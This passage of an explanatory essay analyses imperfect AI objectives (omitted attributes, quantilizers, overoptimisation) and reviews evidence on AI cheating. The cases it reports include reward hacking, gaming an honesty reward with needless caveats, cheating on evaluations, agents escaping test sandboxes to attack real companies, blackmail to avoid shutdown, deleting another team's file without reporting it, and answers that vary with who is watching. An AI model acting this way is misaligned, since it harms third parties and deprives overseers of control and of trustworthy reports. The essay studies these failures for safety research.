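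It is also hard to put into practice, because the principal may care about too many attributes to list. Researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalising an AI for changing the world at all. Armstrong and Levinstein, whom Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, propose measuring the change against how the world would have been if the AI had not existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a reliable version to remain difficult to build.

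### Updating the proxy

Principals can also revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting the principal look at the outcome at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.

Without further assumptions, the principal's safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately (Proposition 3), because the agent could destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before the first check. The paper therefore assumes an efficient agent, which changes each attribute no more than it must to achieve its gain in the proxy.

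By their Theorem 3, the proxy should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the extra value from one more unit of budget). If the proxy covers these attributes and treats the others as fixed at their current levels, any sufficiently small gain in the proxy is also a gain in value. An efficient agent moves budget from attributes where it adds little value to attributes where it adds more.

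Suppose happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4, for a value of 5. A unit of budget then raises happiness eight times as much as it would raise beauty, so the principal puts happiness in the proxy. The agent first uses the two spare units of budget to raise happiness to 2 and value to 6, then starts trading beauty for happiness. Each trade benefits the principal until both attributes reach 3.32, the best feasible outcome, and further trades under the same proxy lower the value.

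How often the principal checks therefore matters a good deal. If happiness rises by 0.5 a week, a principal who checks weekly stops the agent when happiness is at 3.5 and value is 6.62. A principal who checks every four weeks first sees happiness at 3 and beauty at 3.58, and correctly lets the agent continue. By the next check, beauty is at 0 and value is 4.25, which is less than at the start.

Proposition 4 therefore requires the agent to move slowly relative to the time between checks. Limiting the speed of the measured attribute isn't enough, because just before beauty reaches 0 in this example, it is falling about 19 times as fast as happiness is rising.

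The model makes recovery easier than it can be in practice, because it assumes the agent can undo any damage. A principal who found beauty at 0 could switch the proxy to beauty, and the agent would reverse its earlier changes. But an owner who found burst pipes could not fix them by changing the manager's bonus.

Updating can also stall before it reaches the best outcome. Suppose there are three attributes and the proxy can include only one. The guarantee no longer holds once the two most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive, even if the third still gets far more of the budget than it should.

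Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each check, the principal puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome then converges to the best feasible outcome if value has diminishing or constant returns and cost has constant or increasing returns (Proposition 5).

Their content-recommendation example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, diversity at 5 and community well-being at 7, for a total value of 18, with the usual limit of 100 on the sum of squares. The first proxy covers revenue and well-being, and maximising it brings both to 5.43 and raises value to 19.86. The next two rounds raise value to 19.97 and 19.99, close to the maximum of 20. But to choose these proxies, the designer needs to know how well-being, the hardest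 of the four attributes to measure, compares with the other three.

### Measuring what the principal could not measure

Neth objects that the principal used a proxy in the first place because some attributes were hard or impossible to measure. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the principal must be able to measure all of them. An agent also can't reliably hold an attribute fixed if nobody can observe it. Finding the attributes' sensitivities requires measuring true value as well, and a principal who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy.

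The objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are merely expensive to measure. The building's owner might survey the staff about comfort four times a year, even though surveys are too slow and costly for setting a daily bonus. Choosing the next proxy also takes less information than writing down the true objective, because the principal only needs to rank the sensitivities.

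Neth also complains that the combined remedy relies on compactness, the condition that excludes value functions with a lower limit. This matters less for the separate remedies, because the proofs of Proposition 2 and Theorem 3 don't use compactness. (Theorem 3 does require value to have constant or diminishing returns.)

Neth also considers using several proxies at once and requiring the agent to do well on all of them. This protects any attribute that at least one proxy covers, but not attributes that all of them omit.

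### Optimising less hard

If the principal can't complete the objective, the agent could pursue it less thoroughly. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Jessica Taylor's work there, describes such an agent, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0, it picks the distribution's highest-scoring action.

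A quantilizer is never more than 1/*q* times as likely to take any particular action as the base distribution is. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's, and this holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has measured. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might cause one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one. The choice is probably safe even if the chooser can't confirm that any particular apple is good.

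In the happiness and beauty example, suppose people have always chosen a level of happiness between 2 and 4, with every level equally likely, and spent the rest of the budget on beauty.

| How the agent chooses | Average value, floor of *y* at 0 | Average value, floor of *y* at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people (*q* = 1) | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Picks from the top half (*q* = 0.5) | 6.52 | 6.52 |
| Picks from the top tenth (*q* = 0.1) | 6.23 | 6.23 |
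| Maximises happiness over all feasible outcomes | 4.25 | −5.68 |

Mild optimisation improves on imitation, but stronger optimisation does worse. The floor has no effect on any quantilizer because people never came close to it. The agent protects beauty without measuring it because the base distribution came from people who cared about beauty. If the base distribution came from earlier managers who also earned a bonus for low bills, that distribution would give the owner little protection. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution should come from.

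Quantilizing does little to protect against an offset. If the manager that likes warmth picked a random setting within half a degree of its favourite, the owner's loss would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0108.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee against an omission. It splits true reward into an explicit part, which the agent receives, and an implicit part, which the designer leaves out but human demonstrations reflect. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the implicit part has an upper limit but no lower one. Beauty fits this case because the budget keeps it below 4.32 and its floor may be very low. If the implicit part has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

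Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a car to reach a finishing line quickly but rewarded it for being far to the right, so the fully optimising agent parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers achieved higher true reward than full optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. In practice, quantilizers have to learn the base distribution from a limited set of demonstrations, which adds errors that the theory doesn't include.

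The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires a specific combination of two actions, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately at *q* = 0.1 can be 100 times as likely to cause it as an agent that samples from the base distribution, rather than 10 times. MIRI notes that the guarantee is also weaker when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the base distribution's expected harm is then already high.

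### The right amount of pressure

The result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently limited agent can improve on present performance is a more general argument for restraint. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call it Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the base distribution)

The base distribution is an even mixture of the best plans available without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The distance is a standard statistical measure of how much two distributions differ. A larger *λ* means more optimisation pressure. For some proxy and some positive *λ*, the agent does better than the base distribution. This requires only that some of those plans may turn out better than others.

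The result holds because, when *λ* is very small, the agent shifts only slightly towards plans with high proxy reward. If these plans also tend to have higher true reward, the average true reward rises, and the extreme plans remain too unlikely to matter.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't show that the designer has it. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, the agent's only error is to rank the crash first. Its values are slightly negatively correlated with the designers' when the settings are equally likely, so even the gentlest pressure lowers the designers' expected value.

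How strongly a proxy can safely be optimised depends partly on its largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that when a proxy equals the true goal plus an error, strong optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores increasingly go to outcomes with large errors.

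Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its earlier version during training, or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that these limits also reduce what the AI can achieve. They would prefer agents that keep learning what people want, for instance by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about limiting how hard an AI optimises in use, because this weakens all its planning, including the harmless part. It also describes a narrower restriction, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and relies on an overseer's approval instead. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented language-model agents from learning reward hacks that take several steps.

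### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which the principal builds the best proxy available, lets the agent pursue it, and stops the agent when true value starts to fall. The principal then looks for a better proxy and tries again. This requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, since the principal only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

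The rule works under both models if the principal notices at once. With happiness and beauty both starting at 3, an agent that ignores beauty would stop at a value of 6.58. If an agent with an offset raises happiness gradually from below, it would stop at the principal's ideal point instead of its own. But noticing late does more harm with an omission. If happiness rises by another 0.42 before the principal reacts, the agent that ignores beauty wipes out the entire gain. The agent with an offset of 0.5 in the earlier example stops by itself, and the principal never loses more than 0.27.

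Neth acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because value may fall from the first step. The principal may also wrongly blame the agent for a fall, since a natural disaster can lower value while the agent is doing good. The rule also works only if the agent lets the principal switch it off.

Steady improvement is only limited evidence that it is safe to continue. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail and notes that they tend to appear at different levels of optimisation. The last is deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which may not appear until the agent is powerful enough to carry it out.

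## Which model fits present AI systems

An AI system whose ideal point is shifted by a constant amount should do better as it becomes more capable, then level off at a fixed distance from what its principal wants. A system whose objective omits an attribute should help at first and then do harm as optimisation pressure rises. Its measured score keeps climbing while the damage falls mainly on unmeasured attributes.

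The two models are hard to tell apart early on. In the happiness and beauty example with a budget of 20, both attributes start at 3 and beauty has a floor of −10. If each agent raises happiness gradually and lowers beauty only once the spare budget has run out, value rises from 6 to 6.58 with every agent in the table, then falls.

| Agent | Happiness when it stops | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.5 | 3.82 | 6.37 |
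| Gives beauty a tenth of the total weight | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| Gives beauty a hundredth of the total weight | 4.31 | 1.99 |
| Omits beauty | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The four agents behave identically until happiness reaches 3.82. A principal who sees value start to fall therefore can't conclude that the objective omits something. The agents differ in where the fall ends, but finding that out by experiment means letting value keep falling.

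### Optimising a reward model too far

Researchers can trace the whole curve only when they know the true value of every outcome. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set up such a case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers usually optimise a language model against a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the person with a large reward model and treated its scores as true value. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on answer pairs labelled by the large model. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, they used the large model to score the language model's answers.

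They measured optimisation pressure by *d*, the square root of a standard statistical distance between the language model's outputs before and after. They tried two methods of optimisation. One generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the other is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The gain in true value closely followed these formulas:

best of *n* answers: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

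reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The first curve is back to zero gain at twice the distance of its peak, and the second at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation because they started from a better position, but they peaked at about the same distance from their starting point as smaller ones. So size alone did not make over-optimisation worse. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that it did not help either. The survey says that a larger reward model does help, while a penalty for moving away from the original language model only has the same effect as stopping early.

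A constant offset can explain a small dip after the peak but not a long decline. The curve is weaker evidence for an omission, because Gao and colleagues did not deliberately leave anything out. Their proxies imitated the large model's overall score with small errors, and strong optimisation exploited those errors.

Something similar happens in the training of commercial systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to make Claude Mythos Preview more honest. The model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. This is close to Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse, and it worked because people noticed changes that the reward did not measure.

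Training can also make a model pay more attention to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. They found that the model reasoned more about its grader as the run went on.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a faulty proxy in widespread use. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm scored patients by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients received less treatment than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less and their scores were lower.

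Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong with them, because the harm lay in what the algorithm didn't measure. That fits an omission, but a wrong weight describes the case equally well. Cost reflects both how sick people are and how much care they can get, so one could say that the algorithm omitted untreated illness or that it gave too little weight to Black patients' illness. The remedy is the same either way. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess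 illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

The case doesn't test what happens as pressure increases, because the algorithm only ranked patients. It had no way to lower anyone's health to improve its predictions.

### Do human agents show what to expect?

People have always delegated to agents with imperfect objectives, and the results have mostly been tolerable. The economist Robin Hanson appealed to this experience in reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies and gain influence until humans no longer control what happens. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents, meaning what agents receive beyond the minimum needed to get the work done. Rents in economists' models are usually modest. Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have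 to show why, though he doesn't claim that the models rule out large rents.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has observed that since the industrial revolution, whole societies have used more proxies and optimised them harder, and life has got better.

The economics literature is less reassuring than its size suggests, because nearly all its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An owner in such a model knows that the heating manager can reach the frost protection, and writes the contract accordingly. Since the models exclude nasty surprises, they can't show that such surprises are rare. Hanson replies that real workplaces are full of surprises too, and that economists would have added them to the models if leaving them out had made the models fail. A few economists have added them, but the harm in their models follows almost directly from their assumptions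 about what the principal overlooks.

The models also rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, which is the case that matters most for advanced AI. Delegation theory assumes that limits on the agent hold, but the best cap for a known offset is of little use if the agent can remove it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked another company, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

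Christiano doesn't think his scenario requires unusual rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones and do the damage later with the influence they had built up. Economic models measure how much an agent gains from the job but generally leave out what it does with the gains.

Hanson's argument assigns the burden of proof reasonably, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem partly meets it. Their agent can do unlimited damage without hidden information, but only if its objective gives no weight to something valuable. Human agents seldom have such an objective.

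*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argues that people fill the gaps in their contracts from shared norms and institutions, whereas a specified objective contains only what its designers put in. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its way, which its reward doesn't mention. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it either. The worker knows that the employer would object, that other people would disapprove and that a court might read a duty to avoid the vase into the contract.

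In the proxy model, a human worker gives at least some weight to almost everything the employer values. The weights can be very small, as the Sears mechanics showed, but they are usually enough to make the worker stop sacrificing any of these things before it reaches its minimum. If this is why agency losses among people stay modest, the human record is a guide to AI only to the extent that AI systems also have such weights.

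### Norms learned from human text

Language models may well have learned the expectations that a reward leaves out. The box-carrying robot starts with only its reward, while a language model is first trained to predict a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people expect of one another. By the time reward training begins, the model has already learned that people don't want the vase broken. The open question is whether it acts on that when a reward favors doing otherwise.

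The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules forbid. No instructions encouraged cheating, and a second AI system reviewed every run. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*.

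The reviewing system found no attempt to cheat in 86 to 92% of runs, although it may have missed some attempts. This is hard to explain if the models cared only about finding the string. But some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They seem to know the norm against cheating but to give it limited weight.

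Models can also learn the wrong norms from human text. In earlier experiments, Claude models threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer make such threats. In a preliminary experiment described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed cheating by Claude without demonstrating it. The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents.

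A model that follows a norm when working alone may stop following it when working with other models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents did tasks with an automatic check that they could pass by cheating, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

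| What the agent had seen | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with the instruction that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record on the earlier problem, then the same new problem | 32% |

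In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results are hard to reconcile with a constant offset, because a developer who measured an agent's offset when it worked alone would badly underestimate its offset in a team. But the results don't show that the agents lack norms. People also follow their colleagues' example, and a system trained on human writing might have learned to do the same.

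Anthropic has tested what happens when rewards conflict with learned norms for a long time. It further trained a large model on 80 of the company's own training environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The resulting model would do harm to get high scores. In simulations, it attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and the public models Anthropic tested did not go as far.

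This is the clearest evidence that optimising an incomplete reward can erode weights a model already had. It also suggests that careful training can preserve them. When Anthropic stopped to review its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than a tenth of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that adding training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating.

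### Capability and cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its results suggest that the most capable models don't cheat most, as they should if stronger optimisation always brought more harm. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The other team's work mattered to the principal but not to the task as stated, so the case looks very much like an omission.

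| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, some of the strongest models available are at the top of the table, and Anthropic's and Google's newer models cheat less than their older ones. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its smaller comparison. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and Gray Swan's figures fit that explanation.

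The table rules out the idea that capability alone produces cheating. It is weaker evidence about the omission model, which concerns one objective under increasing pressure, because each row is a different AI model with a different objective. The developers with the strongest models may also have done the most to train cheating out of them. A capable agent also has less need to cheat on an ordinary task, because it can usually do the task properly. Anthropic notes that agents are more likely to look for a workaround when a task can't be completed as intended. In AISI's most striking case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

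A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much damage each instance does. If a new model cheats in 4.1% of runs instead of 14.1%, but each instance does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is almost three times as large. AISI expects the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant.

Most of the damage so far has been small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature as benign. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. People are presumably more likely to post about the worst cases, so the true share of severe ones may be lower.

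These losses might be small because the agents' objectives are mild, or equally because their settings limit how much harm they can do. An agent that cheats inside a sealed test can ruin only the test, and a programmer with a backup can restore a file that an agent deletes. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to give the same agents more room to do harm.

### When the agent's options widened by accident

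In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

The models kept to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or of attempts to hide their actions. It did find that they were reckless, continuing the task even when this could harm others. Their reasoning was also biased, and they tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In a separate AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*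 (2026).

These models did more harm when they were able to do more. An agent that gives outsiders little or no weight would do the same, but one with a constant offset would not. Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, though probably few of those runs offered the same opportunity.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments, which re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence, give some idea of the weights. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued despite stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

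An AI model that gave outsiders no weight would have had no reason of its own to stop. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to a model, and harming outsiders, if they are real, counts as a loss of 100. A model that gives this harm a tenth of its proper weight counts it as 10, so it should stop once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the outsiders are real. If it persuades itself that the chance is only 5%, it carries on, as a model that gave outsiders no weight would. Biased reasoning can therefore give a small weight the same effect as an omission until the evidence is overwhelming. Neither the offset model nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's allows for this, because in both the agent sees the facts correctly.

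In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### An omission or a small weight

A model that stops when the harm is certain may still give no weight to the outsiders it was harming. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. It compares this to a medical classifier whose answers looked right on the training data because it had learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. A reward-seeking model would stop harming outsiders once the evidence was unambiguous, since any grader would then mark it down, but it might resume as soon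 as it believed that nobody was checking.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, when questioned afterwards, was more willing to admit that it might have done harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answers. So its statements depended partly on its audience. This doesn't establish whether its actions did too, and it doesn't settle which model fits.

The two explanations call for different safeguards. If a model itself gives a small weight to outsiders' interests, better evidence about the consequences will restrain it, and so will more of the kind of training that raised that weight. If it responds only to its grader, each harm the grader can't detect is an omitted attribute, and a better grader protects only against the harms it can detect.

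An experiment could distinguish them by forbidding some kinds of cheating and checking whether the agent still cheats in other ways. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) presents programming tasks with planted shortcuts, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. The instructions vary in how much they reveal about the shortcut. An agent that avoids only the shortcuts its instructions describe is treating the instructions as a complete list of what matters. If a general request to respect the task's purpose also keeps it away from unmentioned shortcuts, it is filling the gaps as the worker did with the vase.

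Breaking down Gray Swan's average over 25 scenarios could provide a further clue. A model that cheats in 4% of runs might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in one scenario and never in the others. The first pattern would suggest that the model's weights are all slightly too low, while the second would suggest that its objective is missing something specific. In the second case, the average would understate the risk to a principal whose work resembled that one scenario.
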